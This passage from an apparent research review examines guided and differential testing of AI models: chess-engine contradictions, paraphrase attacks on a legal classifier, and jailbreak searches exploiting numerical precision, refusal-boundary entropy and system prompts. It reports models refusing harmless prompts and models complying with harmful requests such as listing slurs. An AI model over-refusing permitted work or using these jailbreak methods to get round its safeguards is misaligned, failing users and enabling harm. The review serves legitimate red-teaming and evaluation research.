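The drop in small gaps may also come from a difference in measurement. In their main test of random boards, Fluri and colleagues compared each board with seven turned or mirrored versions and recorded the largest difference. The genetic algorithm used only the half-turn. They don't say which measure they used for the random search in the table. If they used the largest difference, each random board had seven chances to exceed a threshold. If each comparison had an independent 2.3% chance of a gap above 0.05, about 15% of boards would have at least one.

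This would make the genetic algorithm's advantage on large gaps more impressive, because its boards would have had fewer chances to show one. It would also have used fewer calls, since comparing a board with its half-turn rotation takes two ratings, while comparing it with seven others takes eight. For 50,000 boards, that is 100,000 ratings instead of 400,000.

Counting boards can also exaggerate the number of separate failures. Related boards share most of their pieces, so the 45 boards with large gaps in the first run may be variations on a few positions that Leela misjudges for the same reason. The search may have used as few as three populations, since three that last the full 20 generations are enough to use up 50,000 boards. One possible mutation, a half-turn, gives a board exactly the same gap as its parent because the search then compares the same two boards. Camburu and colleagues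 reported how many of their contradictions were distinct, but Fluri and colleagues give only the share of boards with large gaps. Their experiment shows that the search finds more of these boards, but not that it finds more distinct weaknesses.

The boards were also artificial, since positions without pawns are rare in master-level games. Random testing on positions from real games found failures that matter more to a player. In one such position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

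Random testing finds fewer failures as the engine gets stronger. Fluri and colleagues checked how often Leela's rating of a position changed after it played its own recommended move. Raising the number of nodes from 400 to 3,200 cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. They suggest that contradictions in future models may be so rare that only a guided search can find them, but say nobody knows whether it could find the important ones efficiently.

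### Choosing which fact to paraphrase

Fluri and colleagues also tested a legal classifier, this time using white-box access to decide what to change. The classifier was built on legal-BERT, a language model for legal text. It took a list of facts from a case and predicted whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. For each of 500 cases, they had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact and checked by hand that its meaning was the same.

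When Fluri and colleagues picked the fact at random, the verdict rarely changed, and only where the model's original probability was close to 50%. They then picked the fact to which the model's last attention layer gave the most weight. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts. With this method, 50% of the "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation", while 7% of the "violation" verdicts changed the other way. They take this difference as a sign that the model is strongly biased towards finding violations.

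The experiment shows that a well-chosen change can reveal contradictions that random changes miss. But it doesn't show that inconsistencies in the model's outputs can guide the choice, because attention weights guided it. Each case also involved only one choice, with no search loop.

The result depends heavily on how accurately the paraphrases preserve meaning. A slight change to a minor fact should usually leave the verdict the same, but a similar change to the decisive fact could justify a different verdict.

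A tester without access to the attention weights could start with cases where the model's probability is close to 50%, since random paraphrases changed the verdict only in those cases. This would find more changed verdicts per call, but many would reflect only a small shift in probability, such as from 51% to 49%.

### Guided searches on recent language models

Searches of this kind on recent language models seem to be rare, perhaps because random testing still works well on them. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports inconsistencies even in the leading models of its time. In an earlier test by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, each with ten altered versions of their criminal record. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. That is one contradiction for every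 20 suspects, whereas the random chess search needed about 10,000 boards for each gap above 0.75.

In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) ran a guided search on two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models had to judge the sentiment of a text or summarise it, and a test failed if altering the text changed the result. The search looked for groups of 3 to 30 ways to alter a text, not for individual inputs. Each way was a single alteration, such as deleting characters or replacing words with synonyms, or a combination of up to four.

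Part of the score measures how well a group exposes failures. It multiplies the share of texts on which the result changed by the similarity between the altered and original texts. In one example, an alteration changes the result for 33% of texts and leaves them 0.87 similar to the originals, so it scores 0.29. Another changes the result for 68% of texts but garbles them so badly that the similarity is 0.11, so it scores only 0.07. The other part accounts for the computation required, measured by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The simplest version of the search gives the two parts equal weight.

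Hyun and colleagues tested four genetic algorithms, running each 30 times. All four beat random search on both models and both tasks, mostly by margins that count as large on a standard statistical measure. But the comparison used the same quantities that the genetic algorithms were optimising. According to their published pseudocode, the random search kept the group of alterations that exposed the most failures and ignored cost, so it was at a disadvantage on half the score. The score also favours small groups, because it averages failures over a group but adds up costs. A search can therefore improve a group's score by keeping only a few strong alterations.

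This is useful for someone who wants a set of tests that needs few resources, but it doesn't show that the guided search reached failures that random testing would have missed. The search found alterations that worked well on both tasks and both models, especially replacing words with synonyms that fit the context and what Hyun and colleagues call graphical transformation. A later tester could try these first and skip the search, but synonym swaps still need checking because some of them rightly change a text's rating.

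### Does someone have to guess the cause first?

In all of these experiments, people chose the rule before the search began. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* argues that choosing the rule may be the hard part. A language model has so many possible inputs that finding its contradictions efficiently may require a hypothesis about why it would contradict itself. For example, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may depend on the order of the options. Someone has to suspect this and reorder the options to discover it. A search that changes only the wording of the question would never find it, however good its score. The paper makes this argument about contradictions between a model's stated reasoning and its behaviour, but it applies to other consistency checks as well.

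Two recent studies fit this account, and in both the crucial step was to think of the pair of questions. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models a question with several candidate answers. They asked which answers were correct and, separately, which were incorrect, and the replies often conflicted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests that ask a yes-or-no question comparing two things, then reverse the comparison, so a consistent model should change its answer. Models often changed the facts they gave about the two things to suit their answer. In other cases they kept the facts but changed the argument, a pattern that made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs across eight models with at least 30 such pairs each.

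*Foundational Challenges* also partly answers its own objection. If a program can measure whether an answer fits an earlier explanation, adversarial optimisation could search for changes to the input that break the fit. People would have to supply the measure, but they wouldn't have to guess which inputs fail. The chess experiment worked this way. The rules of chess imply that a half-turn makes no difference on these boards, and the algorithm found boards where it changed the model's output. No such exact measure exists for free text. *Foundational Challenges* notes that people often disagree about whether reasoning is consistent with a model's behaviour, so studies have kept to simple tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

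Language models could supply some of the hypotheses. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), a paper on testing models' explanations with follow-up questions, describes an earlier method in which a second language model writes questions that might lead the target model to contradict itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model writes changes to a problem that look irrelevant but are meant to alter the answer. It is told to focus on subjects where the target model's knowledge is uncertain and to avoid well-known facts and verifiable mathematics. These instructions are a hypothesis about where contradictions are likely, and they resemble the legal result, in which random paraphrases changed only uncertain verdicts.

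The instructions call for changes that alter the model's answer 60–80% of the time, but this figure is a target, not a measured result. The changes only have to look irrelevant, so some may also alter the correct answer.

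## Can disagreement between two models direct the search?

A tester who can't guess which rule a model might break can instead compare its outputs with another model's, a method software testers call differential testing. As *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains, the tester gives the same input to several programs that should meet one specification, and if their outputs differ, at least one has a bug. Like a consistency check, this needs no answer key, and it avoids the false alarms that faulty paraphrases cause.

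*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses disagreement to direct a search for errors in neural networks that classify images and files. The program starts from an input on which several networks agree, then uses gradients to change it so that one network becomes less confident in the shared answer while the others stay confident. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a self-driving network that turned the wrong way after the program slightly darkened the picture of the road.

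Because text changes in discrete steps, a search on language models has to work differently.

### Sentences that two models rank in opposite order

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine language models on which of two sentences a person is more likely to come across. The simplest was a "2-gram" model, a table of how often one word follows another. The most advanced included GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. All nine can compute a probability for any string of words, so the sentence with the higher probability counts as the model's answer.

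Random sentences told them little. In 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, two models preferred the same sentence 84.5% of the time on average, and no model matched human choices significantly better than another. Golan and colleagues therefore built pairs on which two given models, A and B, had to disagree:

1. Take a natural sentence n.
2. Replace its words one at a time, so as to make A's probability as low as possible without letting B's probability fall below the one B gave to n. Stop when eight attempts in a row bring no improvement. Call the result s₁.
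3. Start again from n with the roles of A and B swapped, and call the result s₂.

In symbols, s₁ is the sentence s that solves

minimise log p_A(s), subject to log p_B(s) ≥ log p_B(n)

Model A now assigns s₁ a lower probability than n, and s₂ a probability at least as high as n's, so it ranks s₂ above s₁. The reverse holds for model B, which ranks s₁ higher. One search began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". Lowering GPT-2's probability without lowering that of ELECTRA, another of the nine models, produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Lowering ELECTRA's probability without lowering GPT-2's produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

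Golan and colleagues collected human judgments only after the search had finished. They kept ten strongly disputed sentence pairs for each of the 36 pairings of models, and ten native English speakers judged each pair. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA matched the human choices significantly more often than the other six models. The three weakest models, including the 2-gram table, did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In one pair, RoBERTa scored "Why people who only give themselves to others" higher than "However they will still compare you to others", while GPT-2 and all ten readers ranked them the other way round.

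These scores rank the models, but they aren't failure rates. On a disputed pair, exactly one of the two models matches each reader, so the average score across all nine models is always 50%, however good the models are.

Human readers didn't always agree on these pairs either. At least nine of the ten agreed on 60% of them. Golan and colleagues also selected disputed pairs of real Reddit sentences, where the figure was 36.6%, compared with 52.2% for random pairs. Some of the disputed pairs apparently had no clear answer for people.

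In a comparison that comes closer to measuring failures, Golan and colleagues showed readers a natural sentence next to an altered version that GPT-2 rated as at least as probable and the 2-gram table rated as less probable. Readers chose the altered version only 22 times out of 100. So even a crude table of word frequencies can help expose mistakes in a much stronger model, if it doesn't make the same ones. However, changing the words of a natural sentence mostly makes it worse, so a model that rates the altered version as less probable will usually be right. Golan and colleagues didn't test edits chosen only to keep GPT-2's probability up, without a second model, and those might have fooled GPT-2 nearly as often.

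### One model at two numerical precisions

Two separately trained models can disagree for many reasons. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model with itself. Computers can store and process a model's numbers in various formats, some of which round more coarsely to save memory and time. A developer may test a model's safety in one format and release it in another. The paper's program, PrecisionDiff, runs the same weights in two formats and looks for prompts that one version refuses and the other answers.

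Each prompt consists of a harmful request and an ending that the search writes. If x is the whole prompt, f₁ the version that should refuse and f₂ the version that should comply, the search minimises

L(f₂(x), agreement) + λ · L(f₁(x), refusal)

Here L is the negative log probability that a version assigns to a fixed reply, which either agrees or refuses. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, which weights both terms equally. The search needs white-box access because it uses the gradients of both terms to choose which tokens to replace.

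Suppose for simplicity that each version can only agree or refuse. A prompt that gives both versions a 50% probability of agreeing scores 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.4. A prompt that gives both a 99% probability of agreeing scores 0.01 + 4.61, or about 4.6, which is much worse. So the search steers away from prompts that reliably jailbreak both versions.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on 50 harmful requests, with up to 500 steps for each. The models always chose the most probable next token, and two copies in the same format gave identical outputs, so randomness did not cause the disagreements. The table shows how often the search found a prompt that made the two versions disagree.

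| Model | bfloat16 refuses, float16 complies | bfloat16 refuses, int16 complies | int16 refuses, int8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 64% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94% | 91.5% | 100% |

Successful searches took about 21 steps on average with int8, a very coarse format, compared with 63 and 49 for the other two pairs of formats. All four models are small and open, and date from 2023.

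The judge was also lenient. It checked the first sentence of each reply against a list of stock refusal phrases, so a reply that avoided those phrases could count as compliance even if it contained nothing harmful.

Wang and colleagues compared PrecisionDiff with other searches on the first pair of formats, with a limit of 200 steps. The best of the other searches was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak search that also uses gradients but is designed only to make one version comply.

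| Search | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (repeated mutation of inputs) | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| GCG on the float16 version | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

PrecisionDiff is clearly better at finding prompts that split the two versions, but the table doesn't show that it finds more jailbreaks. When GCG finds a prompt that both versions answer, that prompt is a jailbreak that works in either format, yet it counts as a failure in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that GCG tends to move past the narrow zone where the versions differ. To learn whether disagreement helps find jailbreaks in general, they would have had to count every prompt that the float16 version answered.

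The compute budgets weren't equal either. A PrecisionDiff step took 9.97 seconds on two GPUs, while a GCG step took 5.31 seconds on one. In the same running time, GCG could have taken nearly 400 steps instead of 200. The extra steps might have narrowed the gap on Vicuna, though they seem unlikely to have closed the one on Llama-2.

The search also worked in reverse, finding prompts that float16 refused and bfloat16 answered for 52% to 72% of requests within 200 steps, compared with 62% to 92% in the original direction. On Llama-2, the reverse search did slightly better. Since the search works in both directions, it probably finds prompts so close to the refusal boundary that a rounding difference determines whether the model refuses. The results don't show that one of these formats is simply safer.

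Success rates were even higher, between 90% and 100%, when Llama-2 and the newer Llama-3 8B generated text with some randomness. But random sampling can produce contradictory outputs from a model even in a single format, so some of those disagreements may have little to do with precision.

### Failures that both models share

Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. To determine that, Golan and colleagues asked people. Wang and colleagues used only harmful requests, so the version that complied was wrong.

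When two models agree, they may both be wrong. Suppose two models give yes-or-no answers, and each fails on 10 out of 100 inputs. If their failures are independent, they both fail on one input on average. If they share weaknesses, they might both fail on eight.

| Inputs out of 100 | Independent failures | Mostly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 1 | 8 |
| Only model A fails | 9 | 2 |
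| Only model B fails | 9 | 2 |
| The models differ | 18 | 4 |

Comparing the models reveals nine of A's ten failures if the models fail independently, but only two if they share most of their failures. Disagreement also drops from 18% to 4%, which a tester might take as a sign of better models, although each still fails on 10% of inputs.

Pei and colleagues recognised this blind spot but thought it unimportant in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Language models, however, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked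 wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers, architectures and sizes. Differential testing may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

Disagreement reveals a few more failures on multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers can differ. If the two models in the example gave the same wrong answer to only 60% of their eight shared failures, they would disagree on the other three or so, which would raise the total number of disagreements from four to about seven.

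Shared failures also persist among newer models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models, including GPT-5.5, all failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Some of the 17 problems may be faulty, but the excess suggests that more inputs defeat nearly every model than pairwise comparisons would indicate.

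*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake.

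Adding more models makes it less likely that all of them fail on the same input. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. On those questions, comparing all 15 answers would have revealed a disagreement whenever a model failed. But it would not have reliably identified the right answer. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. It is therefore risky to assume that the odd one out is wrong, as some differential testing does.

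A tester could instead choose a second model that is likely to fail in different ways, as the 2-gram table did when paired with GPT-2. But such a model may often be the one that is wrong. In the pairs that Golan and colleagues built to make GPT-2 and another model disagree, readers agreed with GPT-2 more often than with any of the other eight models, so most of those disagreements revealed an error in the other model.

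### Disagreement as a clue to other failures

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models can also lead testers to another kind of failure, in which models violate their developer's specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of five OpenAI models against the company's published specification for how its models should behave. Scenarios on which models disagreed strongly were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all five models to break the specification.

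Disagreement can reveal a failure common to all five models because each can break the specification in a different way. In many of these scenarios, the specification's own principles conflicted, and a model that followed one could hardly avoid breaking another, so the fault lies at least partly in the specification. The verdicts are also uncertain, since the three leading models that served as judges agreed with each other only moderately. And because the finding compares groups of scenarios, it doesn't show how many more violations a search would find for a given number of queries.

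Measuring disagreement token by token was less useful. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), researchers looked for behavioural differences between two models by finding the tokens on which their predictions diverged most. They divided each divergence by the sum of the two models' token-level entropies, so that scores were high where the models confidently disagreed rather than where both were uncertain. On replies to ordinary users' prompts, the method mostly found low-level differences in how the models continued a text, and no behavioural differences of much interest.

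## Are prompts on which a model wavers closer to its safety failures?

When a single model refuses a harmful request on some tries and answers it on others, a jailbreak may be close to that prompt. If so, a search could look first for prompts on which the model wavers and then for harmful answers.

### What disagreement between samples measures

A request's compliance probability, p, is the chance that a single sampled response complies. In *Furina*, a study of jailbreaks, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) call the refusal boundary the "instability band", which lies between requests the model almost always refuses and those it almost always answers.

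If a tester samples two responses, the chance that the first complies and the second refuses is p(1−p). The opposite order is equally likely, so the two responses differ with probability 2p(1−p).

| p | p(1−p) | Chance that at least one of eight responses complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

As long as the probability p that the model answers is below 0.5, a change of wording that increases disagreement also increases p. A search that keeps the wording with the most disagreement will therefore move towards the refusal boundary. But disagreement falls as p rises above 0.5, so the search would keep a wording that the model answers half the time over one that it answers nine times out of ten. Disagreement is also the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, although a wording with p = 0.9 is a far better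 jailbreak.

The signal is also weak at the start of a search. At p = 0.02, all eight responses are refusals 85% of the time, and the request then looks the same as one the model never answers.

A more basic problem is that the tester has to label each response as a refusal or a compliant answer to calculate p(1−p). The share of compliant answers is then a direct estimate of p, which keeps rising after 0.5 while p(1−p) falls, so she has no reason to use disagreement instead. Disagreement is useful only if she can measure it without labelling the responses, for example from how much they differ in meaning or how uncertain the model is about each token.

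### Rewording harmful requests step by step

Wu and colleagues measured both on harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. They reworded each request in four increasingly drastic ways while keeping its intent, giving five grades including the original. They sampled eight responses to each version. A version counted as a success if an automated judge found useful harmful information, even partial or hedged, in at least one of the eight.

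Their "semantic entropy" is the average distance in meaning between pairs of responses, measured with a small language model that turns text into lists of numbers, so it isn't strictly an entropy.

| Model | Measure | Original | Minor | Moderate | High | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Success | 2% | 4% | 11% | 56% | 77% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.114 |
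| LLaMA-2-7B | Success | 1% | 0% | 1% | 19% | 42% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.141 | 0.147 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Success | 2% | 4% | 26% | 26% | 90% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.359 | 0.363 | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.153 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy can track the refusal boundary. In their interpretation, entropy is low while the model consistently refuses, peaks when the model is unsure how to respond, and drops once it consistently complies. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this pattern well. Those for LLaMA-2-7B show the rise in entropy but not the later drop, possibly because attacks on it did not succeed often enough for the drop to appear.

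LLaMA-3.2-3B doesn't fit this pattern. Its semantic entropy was highest on the original and lightly reworded requests, which it almost always refused. A search that maximised entropy would have kept the versions that succeeded 4% of the time and discarded those that succeeded 90% of the time. Perhaps this model phrases its refusals in many different ways, and the distance measure picks up that variety. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that entropy patterns depend on the model.

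The success rates also don't show that the models wavered on any particular request. Suppose a model always answers 56 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 44. Its success rate is 56%, and p(1−p) is zero for every request. Now suppose that every request has p = 0.1. With eight tries the success rate is 57%, and the model wavers on every one. The gradual rise in success is compatible with both cases, though Wu and colleagues treat it as confirmation that requests pass through an unstable zone.

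If every request had the same p, disagreement would keep growing until the success rate reached 99.6%. Qwen3-8B's semantic entropy had already fallen when the success rate was 77%, so either p varied a lot between requests or semantic entropy reflected something other than refusals.

Repeating the experiment at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random, gave some evidence against widespread wavering. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 roughly halved Qwen3-8B's semantic entropy on the highly reworded requests, from 0.150 to 0.078, but the success rate fell only from 56% to 51%. If most successes had been lucky draws from a model that usually refused, making the responses more alike should have removed more of them. The success rate on LLaMA-2-7B fell further, from 42% to 33% on the strongest rewording, so luck may have mattered more there. The repeat also shows that a semantic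 entropy threshold chosen at one temperature won't work at another.

### Is the link more than a correlation?

Rewording a request changes its length, vocabulary and apparent topic as well as how likely the model is to comply, and any of these changes could make the responses more varied. For example, a request set in an elaborate scenario might produce varied answers even if the model would comply every time or refuse every time.

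Wu and colleagues avoided this difficulty in one test by changing the model instead of the requests. They suppressed a direction in LLaMA-2-7B's internal activations associated with refusal while the model was generating text. Jailbreak success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points on the first four grades and stayed at 42% on the strongest. Semantic entropy changed by about 0.002 at most. So the model became slightly easier to jailbreak without any visible increase in semantic entropy, though the effect on success may have been too small to show up there.

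They also measured both kinds of entropy on several existing jailbreak methods and on one of their own, called Furina.

| Method | Success | Semantic entropy | Token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 8% | 0.091 | 0.289 |
| PAIR | 18% | 0.104 | 0.316 |
| AmpleGCG | 24% | 0.138 | 0.306 |
| AutoDAN | 39% | 0.132 | 0.360 |
| ActorBreaker | 81% | 0.112 | 0.378 |
| Furina | 86% | 0.101 | 0.396 |

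Semantic entropy rises and then falls as the success rate p increases, roughly as p(1−p) would. It is therefore a poor guide to which method works best, and is higher for AmpleGCG, at 24% success, than for ActorBreaker, at 81%. Token-level entropy ranks the methods much better, with only PAIR and AmpleGCG out of order. It also rose at every grade of rewording for all three models at the higher temperature, including LLaMA-3.2-3B.

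Six averages are weak evidence, and the methods produce very different prompts. ActorBreaker, for instance, spreads its attack over several turns of conversation. A search has to compare versions of one request, so a tester would want to know whether the requests on which a model wavers at one grade are the ones that succeed at the next, and averages over all requests can't show this.

### Harmless requests that a model sometimes refuses

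Models waver on harmless requests too. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) call it "semantic confusion" when a model refuses one phrasing of a request and accepts another with the same meaning. They took 2,000 harmless but risky-looking prompts from three existing collections and had five paraphrases written for each. Filters removed paraphrases that strayed too far in meaning, barely changed the wording or fell outside a set range of risk scores. The resulting data set, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, so differences in a model's responses come from the wording rather than random sampling.

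For each refused prompt, their program finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, and scores each pair as

0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift measures how much the two prompts' tokens differ in meaning, and probability shift measures how much the model's probabilities for those tokens differ. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how unpredictable the two prompts are to the model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The refused prompt's Confusion Index is the average over the five pairs. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts whose index is at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

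| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but their Confusion Rates are 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues take this as evidence that how often a model refuses is separate from how consistently it refuses.

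The contrast is partly due to the cut-off. The two models' average indices are 0.737 and 0.670, and the cut-off of 0.75 lies just above the first. A higher index also may not mean a worse contradiction, because the index rises as the two prompts differ more in tokens and perplexity. If a model refuses a prompt and accepts an almost identically worded one, the contradiction is very clear, but the pair may get a low index. A count of the paraphrase sets that contain both refusals and acceptances would be easier to interpret.

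Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's Confusion Rate was highest when it refused low-risk paraphrases. The rate was 59% among refusals of low-risk prompts that shared many words with the original, compared with 28% for high-risk prompts. These figures come from about 32 and 18 refusals, respectively. A second low-risk group, which shared fewer words with the original, had a rate of 27%, so shared wording may explain the difference better than risk does.

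Whenever a model contradicts itself on ParaGuard, the mistake is the refusal, so the contradiction doesn't help someone looking for jailbreaks. A disagreement score can't show which response is the mistake. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of ParaGuard's prompts and accepted the rest. A search guided only by disagreement could use its whole query budget on such prompts without finding a harmful answer.

### When rewording removes the harm

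A tester can start from requests known to be harmful, but the search may reword them into something harmless. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, show how often this happens. They gave 97 harmful requests and 1,836 altered versions of them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A program altered the requests by paraphrasing, swapping in synonyms, inserting or deleting words, or replacing the group of people a request mentioned. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal.

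The classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request and complied with an altered version. Three researchers examined each case and confirmed only 19 (6%) as harmful requests that the model had answered. In 159 cases, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, so the model may have been right both times. In most of the rest, the researchers either judged that the model had not complied, or could not decide whether the altered request was harmful or whether the model had complied.

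Most rewordings preserved the harmful intent (89% in a separate sample of 150), but only 28% of the flagged ones did. Looking for contradictions had picked out the faulty rewordings, because a model that refuses a harmful request and answers a harmless rewording of it appears to contradict itself.

The program altered the prompts without using the models' responses, so this was not a guided search. A guided search would probably have this problem more often, because a rewording that had lost the harmful intent would score well, and the search would keep it and build its next attempts on it.

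Moshood and colleagues ran about 3,400 tests on altered versions of requests that a model had refused. They found roughly one genuine reversal per 180 tests, compared with one flagged case per 11. The true number of reversals may be higher, because nobody checked the responses that the classifiers had labelled as refusals.

### Changing the language, the format or the instructions

Testers have also looked for safety contradictions by translating prompts rather than rewording them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares the safety labels that a model's responses to the same prompt receive in different languages. It measures inconsistency as the entropy of those labels, where 0 means that every language gets the same label and 2 means an even split between four labels. The averages range from 0.51 for Grok-3 to 1.35 for Mistral-7B, so translation alone often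 changes the label, even for the most consistent model.

Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*, apply consistency checks to multiple-choice questions. Their benchmark, LLMSafetyChoice, has 11,911 questions in Chinese and English, with eight safety categories per language. They define seven ways to transform a question and test 11 models on the original and transformed versions, which gives 1,408 combinations of model, language, category and version. They conclude that the method uncovers subtle safety weaknesses.

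The fixed options make two answers easy to compare, which avoids the classifier errors that Moshood and colleagues ran into. But a model that picks the right option on a safety question may still comply with a harmful request, so contradictory answers are at best indirect evidence of a jailbreak. A search could use the seven transformations as its operations, though Xing and colleagues apply them as a fixed set of tests.

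In other experiments, the request stays the same but the system prompt changes, meaning the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, such as "act as a maths teacher". In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three existing attack methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests on seven open models, with no system prompt. They then ran the same jailbreaks with each of five system prompts that describe a personality, such as an agreeable or a conscientious one. None of these prompts mentions safety, and the temperature was 0.

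The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. But a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 54% of the time without a system prompt and as little as 2% of the time with one. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful.

Without an attack, the harmful requests had a success rate of 0% in every condition, so the models did not waver on them. Yet many of the same requests succeeded when a jailbreak was used. A tester who ranked the plain requests by how much the answers varied across system prompts would have found them all tied.

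Six conditions are too few to show how much a model varies in ordinary use, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a small part of the possible contexts. When they tested 15 role prompts shared by users on one model, Llama-2-13B, they found changes from −10 to +50 percentage points. The exact wording of a system prompt also matters. On the same model, the agreeable personality lowered success from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of its description averaged 18%. The five personalities kept the same order after paraphrasing, so their content has some effect, but a single wording can misrepresent the size and even the direction of that effect.

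### Failures without any wavering

A model that always gives a harmful answer is perfectly consistent. Park and colleagues' own measure of stability shows what this means in practice. They calculate it as

1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rate across the six conditions)

A value of 1 means that success never changes. These are the results for the attack that raised success on Llama-2-7B to 58%:

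| Model | Success without a system prompt | Success with the five personalities | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10–58% | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38–86% | 0.621 |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92–100% | 0.950 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94–98% | 0.977 |

Vicuna-7B is the most stable of the seven models because the attack nearly always works on it. Park and colleagues intend the measure to be read alongside the success rate. A search that used instability alone would concentrate on Llama-2-7B, the model that resisted this attack best in its default condition. The index in *IndicSafe* has the same limitation, since a model whose answers are unsafe in every language gets 0, the best possible score.

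Single prompts can fail this way too. Moshood and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs in all five runs of an altered version that asked about another group. Sampling the altered prompt repeatedly gives a disagreement score of zero. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the responses to the two prompts, so comparing responses across wordings can find failures that repeated sampling misses.

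A prompt with p = 0.55 would produce five harmful answers out of five about 5% of the time, so that result doesn't prove that p is 1. Moshood and colleagues also reran the other flagged prompts four times each, and the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the responses as compliant. This suggests that most of these prompts were well past the refusal boundary, but it is only weak evidence about real failures because people had confirmed so few of the flagged cases.

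Comparing responses to different wordings doesn't help either if the model answers all of them. According to the classifiers, Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 3 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 with 4. Moshood and colleagues had to leave these requests out of their search for reversals, since there was no refusal to reverse. If the classifiers were right, these were the easiest failures to find, because a judge needed only one response to each request. A search limited to requests on which the model wavered would have missed them.

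## What directs the search in attack-driven red-teaming?

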